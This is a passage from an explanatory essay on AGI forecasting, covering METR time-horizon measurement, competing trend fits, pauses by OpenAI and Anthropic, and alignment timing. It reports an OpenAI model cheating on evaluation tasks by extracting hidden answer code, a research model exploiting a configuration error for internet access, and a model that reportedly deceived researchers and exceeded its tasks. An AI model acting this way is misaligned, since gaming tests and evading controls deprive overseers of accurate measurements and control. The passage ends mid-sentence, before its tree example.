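Forecasters who use the AI Futures Model supply their own projections of how much computing power the leading company will have. Epoch AI's GATE model instead calculates investment. In GATE, investors spend more on AI when they expect automation to be profitable, automation raises economic output, and the larger economy can buy more chips. GATE bases its compute requirement on the same brain-based reasoning that Cotra and Davidson use. AI Futures Project reports that GATE's median settings give AGI in 2034.

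Researchers can therefore use GATE to study questions that the AI Futures Model can't address by itself, such as what happens if investors become more cautious. But GATE requires assumptions about how investors behave during a transformation that none of them has lived through. GATE's date doesn't confirm the AI Futures Model's dates, even where they are close, because GATE relies on the brain-based requirement, whose accuracy nobody can check yet.

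A cruder economic forecast uses only AI companies' current revenue and its growth rate. In December 2025, AI Futures Project estimated that the leading companies earned about $20 billion a year and that this was growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, revenue would reach $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The calculation assumes that nothing slows the growth, but every earlier fast-growing technology industry eventually levelled off.

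### Can wide error bars hide a decisive assumption?

In December 2025, Lifland's overall forecast for an automated coder had an 80% interval from mid-2027 to 2085. Even a 58-year range might not allow for some mistakes, as the AI 2027 model shows. In its superexponential simulations, the present doubling time mostly varied between 2.5 and 9 months. Because *d* was fixed at 0.9, the horizon became infinite between 25 and 90 months after the start in about 80% of these simulations, even before any research speed-up. The exponential simulations supplied many of the late dates that made the whole forecast look cautious, but the untested value of *d* determined much of the early half.

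An adjustable public model makes this kind of problem much easier to find. Because the code was public, titotal could run it backwards and find the faulty speed-up. The current website also lets a sceptic switch to an exponential trend. But the original AI 2027 model had no setting for adding diminishing returns to research.

The three ways of setting the requirement in the August version still share an assumption, because they all rely on the same simulation of how quickly effective compute grows. Comparing their results therefore can't reveal an error in that simulation. The group's figures for computing power and staff had not changed since December, and Halstead already thought the projected spending on AI was too low.

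## What if the trend bends or a new architecture is needed?

Forecasters who extend METR's time-horizon trend assume that the measurements behind it are reliable and that the trend will keep its shape. Some researchers doubt that it will, because they think reaching human-level intelligence will require a new kind of system rather than language models.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's test consists of about 230 tasks that take people between a second and more than 20 hours. An AI system usually attempts each task eight times, and METR marks every attempt as a pass or a fail. METR then fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the results:

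P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, and METR fits *h* and β to the system's record. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is 50%, so *h* is the 50% time horizon. β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h ÷ 4^(1/β). With a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a β of 0.6, roughly the values for Claude Opus 4.6, the 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours.

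A single logistic curve covers every task length, so a poor fit to short tasks distorts the result for long ones. The curve predicts that a strong system will almost certainly pass very short tasks, but AI systems occasionally fail tasks that should be easy. Fitting those failures makes the curve shallower, which tends to overestimate the 50% horizon and underestimate the 80% horizon. To measure this effect, METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though performance improved on short tasks and stayed the same on the rest.

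In March 2026 METR tested how much several other choices matter for recent systems:

| Choice | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Selecting different tasks | Often a factor of 2 in either direction |
| Using another reasonable curve | Down by up to 35% |
| Leaving out tasks that are publicly available | Usually within 10%, but down 40% for Opus 4.6 |
| Correcting for errors in the human times | Down by about 30%, though METR can't rule out anything from 0% to 60% |

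The horizon of Opus 4.6 falls from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes when only private tasks are counted. Almost all of its advantage on the public tasks came from a few research engineering tasks, including one that it passed on every attempt and Opus 4.5 had always failed. METR found no sign of memorisation in simple checks, and Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, though such training would explain the result. METR suspects that a handful of tasks can move the estimate this far.

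The human times are another weak point. As of January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. It later calculated that 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of 4 of the true time. The tasks listed as longest are therefore likely to include many that METR overestimated, which overstates the strongest systems' horizons. When METR tried to correct for this and also left out the public tasks, the standard curve gave Opus 4.6 a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes.

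Going from 5 hours 20 minutes to 12 hours takes 1.2 doublings, or about five months at the 131-day doubling time that METR found for the period since 2023. If METR had overestimated every system's horizon by the same proportion, forecasts based on the trend would be only about five months too early. But the correction for human times makes little difference to systems older than Opus 4.5, so applying it would also flatten the recent trend, and the effect on a forecast would grow with every further doubling.

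Cheating can matter much more than any of these choices. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that METR tested in June 2026, had a higher detected rate of cheating than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated three horizons for it:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
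|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The highest value is at least 4.6 doublings above the lowest, which is about 20 months of progress at 131 days per doubling. METR doesn't consider any of the three a robust measurement, and it judged from other benchmarks that Sol was not far ahead of its rivals. Counting cheating as failure makes sense for an employer who wants honest work, but it may underestimate what a system can do, because a system that cheated might have been able to solve the task properly.

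METR has since broadened its tests. Its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026) used just five tasks, including a contest to train a small language model quickly on a limited budget. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) updated METR's trend and added longer and more open-ended tasks.

### Several curves fit the same data

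The exponential growth of the past few years is probably real. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimated each task's difficulty from which AI systems solve it, then converted difficulty into the time a human would need. It found that the 50% horizon doubled about every six months, close to METR's original result.

The same historical data can fit several different forecasts. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an independent analyst's statistical reanalysis from early 2026, uses item response theory, a method from educational testing. The method estimates each AI system's ability and each task's difficulty together, so two tasks that take people equally long can still differ in difficulty. The analyst then tried four curves for how ability rises over time. Ability is on a logarithmic scale, so a straight line means exponential growth in the time horizon.

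| Trend in ability | One-month horizon: average date and 95% interval | 125-year horizon: average date and 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Quadratic, which accelerates | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
| Power law, which can accelerate or slow down | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
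| Saturating, which levels off | Almost never | Almost never |

The analyst compared the fits by estimating the probability each curve would give to a result left out of the data, then adding up the logarithms of these probabilities. The totals differed by at most about 6 points, which the analyst treated as a tie, and the Brier scores were all about 0.067. But the linear and quadratic curves reach a 125-year horizon 31 months apart, and the saturating curve gives almost no chance of reaching it. Giving the four curves equal weight therefore implies about a 25% chance that AI never reaches even a one-month horizon along this trend. The intervals in the table all omit this possibility. As the analyst acknowledges, they are also too narrow because the analysis treats the human times as exact.

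Thomas Kwa, who works at METR, objected that the reanalysis started too late. METR has data back to 2019, and he expected the linear curve and a slightly accelerating power law to fit the full record best. The analyst refitted all four curves to the longer record and found that their scores were even closer, within about 3 points. But the longer record has a visible bend that a single smooth curve fits poorly. Tomas Korenblit, a data science student, later fitted two straight lines and put the bend in early 2024, with ability rising more than seven times as fast afterwards, though the two lines fitted only slightly better than one.

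METR's staff had a better objection to the analyst's other claim, that METR's 80% horizons are about ten times too long. "80% success" could mean success on a task of average difficulty for its length or on a random task of that length. In the reanalysis, the horizon is much shorter for random tasks, because unusually hard tasks lower the success rate more than unusually easy ones raise it. The analyst thought METR had measured average tasks. Kwa and Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with METR, replied that METR fits its curve to all the tasks at each length, so its horizons are already close to those for random tasks. The analyst accepted that METR had not measured average tasks, but still doubted that its horizons matched those for random tasks.

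For the newest system in the original data, probably Claude Opus 4.5, the reanalysis gave a horizon of about 5 minutes for random tasks, while METR gave 42 minutes. Barry's own model gave recent leading systems about twice METR's figures. This disagreement is a serious problem for judging what AI can do reliably today, but it matters less for forecasts. On the linear curve, switching from average tasks to random ones delays a one-month horizon at 80% success by only 20 months, because the switch lowers the estimates for all systems together.

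Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), of the University of Pennsylvania, fitted an S-shaped curve to the time horizon itself instead of its logarithm in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* They found that the curve passed its inflection point, after which growth slows, in June 2025. Their curve had a mean squared error of 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. This comparison favours their curve, as they partly acknowledge, because METR fitted its exponential to the logarithm of the time horizon. Squared errors on the ordinary scale also depend almost entirely on the few systems with the longest horizons.

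An S-curve of this kind reaches half its final height at the inflection point. METR's best measured horizon was about an hour and a half in April 2025 and a little over two hours in August, so a June inflection implies a ceiling of about four hours. Ge and colleagues posted their paper in February 2026, the month Anthropic released Opus 4.6. Even the reduced estimate for that model, 5 hours 20 minutes, is above that ceiling. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* puts the paper first in a list of premature predictions that a trend would level off, ahead of official forecasts of solar power.

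Ge and colleagues also proposed a more interesting model, and that failure doesn't refute it. It calculates AI ability by multiplying the contributions of two technologies, basic language models and the training that teaches them to reason step by step. Each contribution follows its own S-curve, but their product keeps growing roughly exponentially as long as a new technology speeds up while the old one slows down. In their fit, basic models passed their inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning would pass its own in June 2026. Their forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026, then drops below it unless there is another breakthrough.

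Independent evidence suggests that reasoning training changed the trend. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight curves on four measures of AI ability by fitting each curve to earlier results and checking how well it predicted later ones. Progress had sped up on three of the measures. A pair of straight lines described those three best, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as other models. This supports the idea that new methods sustain the trend, but it doesn't show that gains from reasoning training are about to run out. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that, as of November, METR still found exponential improvement in some abilities. A few months of data after July are too little to reject the slowdown that Ge and colleagues described.

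### Are present methods enough?

More curve-fitting can't settle the shape of the trend, so forecasters also need a view on what causes progress. Today's leading AI systems are large neural networks that companies first train to predict text and then improve with reinforcement learning, which rewards them for succeeding at tasks. People who say AGI needs a new architecture mean that no amount of extra computing power, data and refinement will turn these systems into AGI.

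Supporters of present methods can point to supposed limits that fell quickly. The best score on ARC-AGI-3, which tests systems in unfamiliar environments, rose from under 1% to more than 60% in the six months to September 2026, even though critics have long said that language models recombine what they have seen and can't learn something new. With OpenAI's own supporting software, GPT-6 Astra also needed 51.7% fewer actions per level on average than human solvers, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. The test's designers caution that its closed, predictable puzzles don't capture the complexity of the real world. Still, the low scores in March did not reflect a fundamental barrier.

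Present methods might also lead to AGI indirectly, by speeding up AI research enough to help people find whatever is missing. A limit on language models need not then delay AGI by much. The best evidence for this is METR's estimate, in its review of Anthropic, that progress on well-defined tasks had roughly doubled in speed. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz emphasises that METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. He also notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. But the evidence that Anthropic removed before publication includes the analysis of bottlenecks. Faster work on well-defined tasks also doesn't show that AI can come up with a new architecture.

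The best-known critic is Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who led AI research at Meta. He thinks that text contains too little information about the physical world, and that human-level AI will need to learn an internal model of the world from sources such as video and use it to plan. He has also made a mathematical argument. If a system has an independent chance *e* of making a fatal error at each step, its chance of completing *n* steps is:

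P(success) = (1 − e)ⁿ

With a 1% error rate, a system has a 37% chance of completing 100 steps and almost no chance of completing 1,000.

The argument explains why AI systems struggle with long tasks, but it doesn't set a permanent limit. Halving a small error rate roughly doubles the number of steps a system can complete, so we would expect time horizons to grow if error rates keep falling. Errors also aren't always fatal, since a system can notice and correct them. With a constant rate of fatal errors, the 80% horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon. METR's first paper on time horizons, originally titled *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found that it was about a fifth. Success therefore falls more gradually with task length than LeCun's formula predicts, although the mixture of easy and hard tasks could also produce this pattern.

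LeCun's point about the physical world has more support. METR found that time horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, partly because AI systems perceive images poorly. METR also put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Exponential growth can close such large gaps quickly. A horizon 50 times shorter is 5.6 doublings behind, or about two years at 131 days per doubling. A sceptic therefore needs evidence that the weaker abilities are growing more slowly, not just that they are weak today.

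METR's November tests found a weakness closer to AI research. The AI systems designed new evaluations, none of which METR's researchers considered useful. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Narayanan's co-author Sayash Kapoor told reporters he wasn't surprised, Newsroom America reports. If AI can't judge which research is worth doing, it will have trouble finding an architecture to replace its own, which makes the indirect route to AGI less likely to work.

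Another new benchmark looks bad for present methods. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) tested AI systems on professional work in 11 fields, and the best scored 12%. All the systems scored zero in law, according to the Turkish technology site Tamindir (*En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*). But low scores at launch are weak evidence of a lasting barrier, because designers of hard benchmarks look for tasks that current systems fail. Safety filters also lowered some GDPx scores. Without the three fields that the filters affected, GPT-6 Astra would have ranked first instead of third.

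Slow growth over time would be better evidence for the sceptics. Naam found such growth in OpenAI's data on real tasks, but his comparison covers only a few months and one company.

A less drastic explanation for many of these failures is a lack of good feedback. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer. A computer can test code, but it may take years to find out whether a research direction was a good choice. Epoch AI found its three accelerations mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. If feedback is the problem, companies might solve it with better training and keep the architecture.

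The evidence from 2026 favours present methods on work that computers can check and leaves the question open elsewhere. Several observations over the next few years would help to settle it:

| Area | If present methods are enough | If AGI needs a new architecture |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement, such as designing useful evaluations | Scores start to climb, as they did in coding | Scores stay low while coding keeps improving |
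| Visual and physical tasks | Horizons grow about as fast as for software | Horizons grow much more slowly |
| Learning during a long job | Systems retain and use what they learn for months | Systems keep forgetting, whatever their size |
| Extra computing power | Each tenfold increase keeps bringing similar gains | Gains shrink on several kinds of test at once |

Forecasters would first need to agree on what counts as a new architecture. Reasoning models mostly kept the existing network design and changed the training, so some forecasters can call them a refinement and others a breakthrough. If every successful change is counted as a "present method" afterwards, no evidence could show that present methods were insufficient. For a fair test, forecasters could list the methods in use today and later check whether the first AGI was built with anything fundamentally different.

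### Allowing for an unsound model

A forecaster who can't resolve these disputes can still include them in her probability. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg explained how in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), a paper on unlikely disasters such as a particle accelerator destroying the Earth. If *X* is the event and *A* is the claim that the model is sound, then:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

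P(X | A) is the model's forecast, P(A) is how far the forecaster trusts the model, and P(X | not A) is a fallback, the chance of the event if the model is unsound. Suppose a model gives a 60% chance of AGI by the end of 2035, the forecaster trusts it at 70%, and her fallback is 15%:

0.60 × 0.70 + 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.465, or 46.5%

The forecaster's estimate should also include the chance that AGI arrives by 2035 even if the model is wrong. Stopping at 0.60 × 0.70, which is 42%, would treat that chance as zero.

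Ord and his colleagues focused mainly on tiny probabilities, where the fallback can matter more than the model. If a safety calculation gives a one-in-a-billion risk, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the calculation is flawed and a one-in-a-thousand risk in that case, the total risk is about one in a million. The correction is milder for AGI because the model's probability is already large. In the example, lowering trust in the model from 70% to 50% gives an overall probability of 37.5%. Raising the fallback from 15% to 40% instead gives 54%.

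The fallback is hard to choose because it has to apply to worlds in which the model is wrong. Surveys are an obvious source, and the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel implied roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, so 15% by 2035 is in a reasonable range. But experts' answers already include the possibility that a model like hers is right. Suppose a survey gives 20%, and the experts give 10% weight to a model whose estimate for the same event and date is 60%. Their forecast for worlds where that model is wrong is then (0.20 − 0.06) ÷ 0.90, or about 16%. Survey results also depend on wording, and the AI Impacts questions about tasks and about occupations would give very different fallbacks.

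Astral Codex Ten suggests Lindy's law as a default for people who don't trust any detailed model. On this rule, the median time that a trend has left equals the time it has already lasted. With the usual assumptions, a trend that has lasted *T* years has this chance of lasting at least *s* more:

P(continues) = T ÷ (T + s)

By Lindy's law, a trend that began in 2019 and has lasted seven years has a 7 ÷ 9, or 78%, chance of lasting two more years and a 44% chance of lasting nine more, until 2035. If the trend instead began with the bend in 2024, it has lasted two years, and its chance of lasting until 2035 is 18%. The forecaster also has to convert the chance that the trend survives into a chance of AGI. And if she distrusts her model because she thinks the trend may break, she can't use Lindy's law for the fallback, which is supposed to cover the worlds in which the trend does break.

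If the trend bends or AGI needs a new architecture, it makes more sense to estimate the chance of a new method. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, dates from 2017, and OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024. If advances of that size arrive at random about once every seven years, the chance of at least one in the next nine years is 1 − e^(−9/7), or 72%. If there is a one-in-five chance that such an advance leads to AGI by 2035, the chance of AGI by then through this route is about 14%. Two advances are a very poor basis for estimating a rate, and the rate could rise if AI speeds up research. But even if AGI needs a new architecture, it isn't necessarily decades away.

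A low fallback also implies that the model, if unsound, is more likely to be too optimistic than too pessimistic. Suppose the chance of AGI by 2035 is 8% if the model is too optimistic and 78% if it is too pessimistic. A 15% fallback then implies that an unsound model is nine times as likely to be too optimistic as too pessimistic. If both errors were equally likely, the fallback would be 43% and the final answer about 55%. Forecasters who treat possible error only as a reason for later dates should explain why they expect the model to be too optimistic, especially after years in which most forecasters underestimated AI.

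The formula applies to a model's raw output, before any adjustment. Brendan Halstead's model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030, and he had already lowered this to 60%. With a 15% fallback, his adjustment is equivalent to giving the model about 82% weight. A planner who discounted his 60% again for the same possible errors would count them twice.

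## How should forecasts allow for laws, pauses and safety measures?

A model of AI progress can be right about the technology and still give the wrong date, because a government may ban large training runs or a company may hold back a finished system. Some forecasters therefore predict a *feasible* date, when AI would cross the threshold if nobody deliberately slowed it down. Others predict an *expected* date, which allows for laws, wars, pauses and anything else that might delay AI.

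### Feasible dates and expected dates

Few published forecasts carry either label, but their conditions usually show which kind they are:

| Forecast | Condition | Kind of date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, and no government slows it | Feasible |
| AI Impacts survey, every task | Science continues without major disruption | Feasible |
| Extrapolations of METR's time horizons | The past trend continues | Feasible |
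| Forecasting Research Institute's panel | None in its definition of AGI | Expected |
| Metaculus | None, since the question resolves on what happens | Expected |

A forecast can easily state that it assumes no slowdown. In November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #195* that AIs capable of all remote work might arrive within a year "if trends continue and we don't slow down". But a headline can easily keep the date and drop the condition, which turns a feasible date into a prediction.

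Kokotajlo's August median for top-expert AI is November 2028, while the Metaculus median for general AI is October 2032. Part of the gap comes from the different thresholds, and part could come from slowdowns, which only the Metaculus forecasters had to consider. The gap therefore may not mean that Kokotajlo expects much faster technical progress.

Confusing the expected date with the feasible date could mislead a government. Suppose a minister reads an expected date of 2032 and decides that AI is too far off to need a law. If the forecasters chose 2032 because they assumed that governments would pass such laws, she is deciding against a law because of a forecast that assumes it will pass. She needs the feasible date and an estimate of how much her law would change it.

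The two kinds of forecast must also be tested differently. If a moratorium begins in 2027 and AGI hasn't arrived by 2030, a forecast that AGI would arrive in 2028 was wrong, but a forecast that it would be feasible in 2028 remains untested.

### The arithmetic of delay

A forecaster can turn a feasible date into an expected one with a simple formula. If *F(t)* is the chance of arrival by time *t* without a pause, *q* is the chance of a pause and *d* is its length, then:

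P(by t) = (1 − q) × F(t) + q × F(t − d)

After a pause of length *d*, AI is only as advanced as it would otherwise have been *d* years earlier. Suppose the chance of arrival is 50% within five years and 25% within three, and there is a 40% chance of a two-year pause:

0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 25% = 40%

The pause changes the answer only in the 25% of cases where AI would otherwise have arrived between the third and fifth years. If AI would have arrived sooner, it still arrives within five years despite the delay. So the forecaster needs the chance of a pause in that 25% of cases, which may differ from the overall chance because governments are probably more likely to act when AI is improving quickly. If the chance of a pause in those cases is 60%, the chance of AI within five years is 25% + 0.4 × 25% = 35%, even if the overall chance of a pause is still 40%.

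The length of the pause matters as much as its probability. This table uses a lognormal curve that passes through both points in the example:

| Length of pause | Chance of arrival within five years if the pause is 40% likely | If the pause is certain |
|---|---|---|
| 11 days | 49.9% | 49.7% |
| 6 weeks | 49.5% | 48.8% |
| 1 year | 45% | 38% |
| 2 years | 40% | 25% |
| Permanent | 30% | 0% |

The formula assumes that the pause falls entirely within the five years. If a two-year pause is certain but starts only at the end of the fourth year, the chance of arrival within five years is 38% instead of 25%, because the pause cannot prevent arrivals in the first four years.

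It also assumes that all progress stops during the pause and that nobody catches up afterwards. In his interview with Wiblin (2026), Ord described how a halt could backfire if computing power accumulated and many developers waited just below the forbidden level, ready to race when the halt ended. If they then made up half of the time lost in a two-year pause, the real delay would be one year, and the 40% in the example would become 45%.

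Ord also thinks the opposite could happen. People might come to see a long halt as normal, and investors might stop betting on its end. He prefers a moratorium, which lasts until society decides to lift it, to a pause, which implies that development resumes automatically. A moratorium has no fixed length *d*, so a forecaster should average F(t − d) over the lengths she finds plausible.

### What the pauses of 2026 delayed

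A pause in 2026 gives forecasters some evidence about *q* and *d*. In September OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October without internet access. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes an OpenAI statement that the pause lasted 11 days. That is far too short to affect a forecast measured in years, though the fixes may have made OpenAI's work safer.

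OpenAI also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model reportedly tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November (Bloomberg, 2026, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*), so customers waited at most about seven weeks longer for an upgrade. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) reports that the new model beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2% on a test of AI agents at less than a third of the cost.

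GPT-6.1 existed by September, but the public did not have it in October. A forecaster would therefore have been right that a model with its abilities would be feasible by September, but wrong to predict public access in October.

On 30 November, Anthropic announced a longer delay, moving the start of its next model's pretraining (the initial and most expensive stage of training) from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident caused the delay, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would extend it if he was not satisfied with progress on safety. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research continues and will make up some of the lost time. The delay did not stop releases either. The Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба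 на контрол* (2026) notes that Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 earlier in November.

Six weeks matter more to Anthropic than to the world. By Amodei's estimate, which WPXI reports, the leading US developers are usually within a few months of each other, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months. If the leading developer pauses alone, the first arrival moves by no more than its lead:

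Delay to first arrival ≈ the smaller of the pause and the lead over the next developer

By this rule, if every US company paused for two years and no Chinese company did, the first arrival would be delayed by only about six to twelve months. The delay could be longer if Chinese developers depend on US companies for ideas, or shorter if US researchers move to countries that have not paused. Scientific American reported that in June Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing AI development, loosely modelled on missile treaties, and said all the leading laboratories would need to take part.

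Anthropic is also testing a limit on the use of AI to build better AI. For 14 days after a new frontier model finishes training, its researchers may not use it to improve the next generation's capabilities, though they may use it for safety work, as Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports. Amodei wants a law that sets this wait at 60 to 90 days. A 75-day wait would not delay AI by 75 days, because research continues with the older model. If the new model would multiply the speed of research by *s*, then:

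Delay for each generation = wait × (1 − 1/s)

The delay is about a week if the new model speeds up research by 10%, and more than five weeks if it doubles the speed. The rule would therefore cause little delay while AI improves steadily and much more if AI began to accelerate its own development sharply, which is the situation that worries Amodei.

Companies' written commitments have been a poor guide to what they do. Semafor reported that Anthropic dropped a pledge in February 2026 to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, yet nine months later the company voluntarily delayed its next model. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presented the new measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, so Anthropic could change course again. President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on 29 September,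 but it is also voluntary. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. None of these would delay a model unless a company chose to act on its auditor's findings.

These events suggest that *q* is high for a pause of days or weeks. They provide very little evidence about the chance of a two-year pause, the one that would change most forecasts. The longest delay Amodei has described lasted about six months, when Anthropic held back the first version of Claude, as he recalled at the Council on Foreign Relations. That also delayed a release rather than the underlying research.

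A long pause would probably need a law or a treaty, and forecasters disagree about how likely either is. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, which may change the chances of a federal law. Amodei still thinks stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable.

Ord is more hopeful about a treaty between the United States and China, because he expects increasingly capable systems to make the danger easier to see. The usual objection is that neither side could check whether the other was complying, but Ord replies that most people who raise it have thought about it for less than a day. Cold War negotiators took a long time to work out that each side could prove it had destroyed bombers by sawing them in half on the runway, where the other side's spy planes could see them.

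He also warns against predicting behaviour from incentives alone. Intellectuals around 1900 would have expected people to engineer their descendants' genes as soon as they could. People have since gained much of that ability but mostly decided it was wrong to use it. The comparison is encouraging, but companies never stood to profit from genetic engineering as they do from AI.

### How forecasts change behaviour

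Laws and pauses partly depend on what people expect AI to do, so a forecast that prompts a slowdown becomes less accurate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress partly because he had become convinced that AI was advancing drastically faster than before. His company's delay followed in November.

A forecaster can try to allow for the effect of her own forecast. Suppose the true chance of transformative AI arriving within five years is 60% minus half the chance she publishes, because governments respond to alarming forecasts. If she ignores this response and publishes 60%, the true chance falls to 30%. The only accurate forecast is 40%, because publishing it makes the true chance 40% too.

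Forecasts can also be self-fulfilling, as Moore's Law was, when each company hurries because it expects its rivals to. Amodei argues for continuing to build AI partly to stop authoritarian states from getting there first. He also hopes to start a "race to the top", in which Anthropic's good practices push competitors to adopt them. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which encourages others to join that race.

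In a race between AI companies, more than one forecast can be accurate because forecasts can affect how much the companies invest. Suppose they invest cautiously when the published chance is below 50%, which makes the true chance 30%, and invest heavily when it is above 50%, which makes the true chance 70%. A forecast of 30% is then correct if everyone believes it, and so is a forecast of 70%. In that case, a good track record would not show which forecaster understood the technology better.

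*The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026) describes the belief that disaster is inevitable as both false and self-fulfilling. That is plausible, because people who think nothing can help have little reason to take precautions. But it doesn't apply to every frightening forecast, since someone who hears that the chance of disaster is 20%, and that precautions could halve it, has a good reason to act.

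### Will safety measures arrive in time?

A pause can reduce the risk from AI as well as postpone it, because it gives researchers more time to solve *alignment*, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. In an essay for a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, a modeller with experience in health economics argued that the usual estimates of AI risk give the probability that a chain of events ends in catastrophe, when they should give the probability that it does so *before* someone solves alignment.

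He surveyed people interested in AI risk in 2022. Their median date for an AI catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, depending on how he asked, and their median date for solving alignment was 2060. The dates are very uncertain, and about 20% of respondents expected the solution first, though the medians alone would put it a few years too late.

The modeller ran thousands of simulations, using dates drawn at random from the survey. In each one, AI could cause a catastrophe, researchers could solve alignment, or an unrelated event such as a nuclear war could happen first. When he allowed for the order of events, the estimated risk of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI fell by about a third, from 9.8% to 6.7%. Some of that reduction is not reassuring, because it comes from simulations in which another disaster happened first.

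The result depends on several assumptions:

- **One perfect solution.** The model treats alignment as a single discovery that removes all the risk. Suppose that alignment explains the whole fall of 3.1 percentage points. If a real solution removed only half the risk, because it was imperfect or some developers ignored it, the estimate would be a little over 8%.
- **No double counting.** Respondents may already have allowed for a timely solution when they estimated the chance of catastrophe. In that case, the model subtracts the same good news twice, and the original figure of 9.8% is closer to what they believe.
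- **How the dates are related.** Fast AI progress could bring both the danger and the solution forward, since researchers can use AI to work on alignment.

The chance that a solution arrives before a catastrophe depends on how the two dates are related. Suppose the catastrophe would come in 2045 or 2065 and the solution in 2050 or 2070, each date being equally likely. If the dates are independent, the solution has a one in four chance of coming first. If fast progress brings both forward together, the only possible pairs are 2045 with 2050 and 2065 with 2070, so the solution never comes first.

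If a pause delays the catastrophe by six years without slowing work on alignment, the chance that the solution comes first rises from 25% to 75% when the dates are independent, and from zero to 100% when they are linked. Linked dates therefore make waiting for a solution a worse plan, but they could make a pause that protects alignment research an even better one. Anthropic's delay is meant to work this way, since the company is moving dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, with more than 100 to follow.

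The modeller also tested a delay to AI itself and found that moving its invention from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk. Each year of delay added about 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a good outcome, though he doubted that his model was sophisticated enough to support that figure. The estimate assumes that alignment researchers mainly lack time. If they mainly lack access to advanced models, delaying those models could also delay a solution to alignment.

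### Conditional forecasts and the effects of policy

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that people's choices change the size of the risk from AI, so building it is not like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the right choices can make the risk very small. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it, and doubts that careful management will be enough. They disagree about how much the risk would fall if developers were careful, and a single overall probability of disaster can't settle that.

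Sarma and colleagues similarly argue that knowing an event has a 20% chance of happening does little to help an official judge whether a particular action would change that probability. They recommend conditional questions, such as how AI timelines would change under different investment or diplomatic strategies.

The Forecasting Research Institute developed a method called *conditional trees* for choosing such questions. Experts first name earlier events that would change their minds about a distant outcome, such as human extinction caused by AI. Forecasters then estimate the chance of that outcome given each possible result of an earlier event. The event makes a useful branch if these estimates differ a lot and nobody can be nearly certain how the event will turn out.

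Here is a small tree with invented numbers. It branches first on the speed of AI progress and then on whether a government passes a law that requires licences for powerful models:

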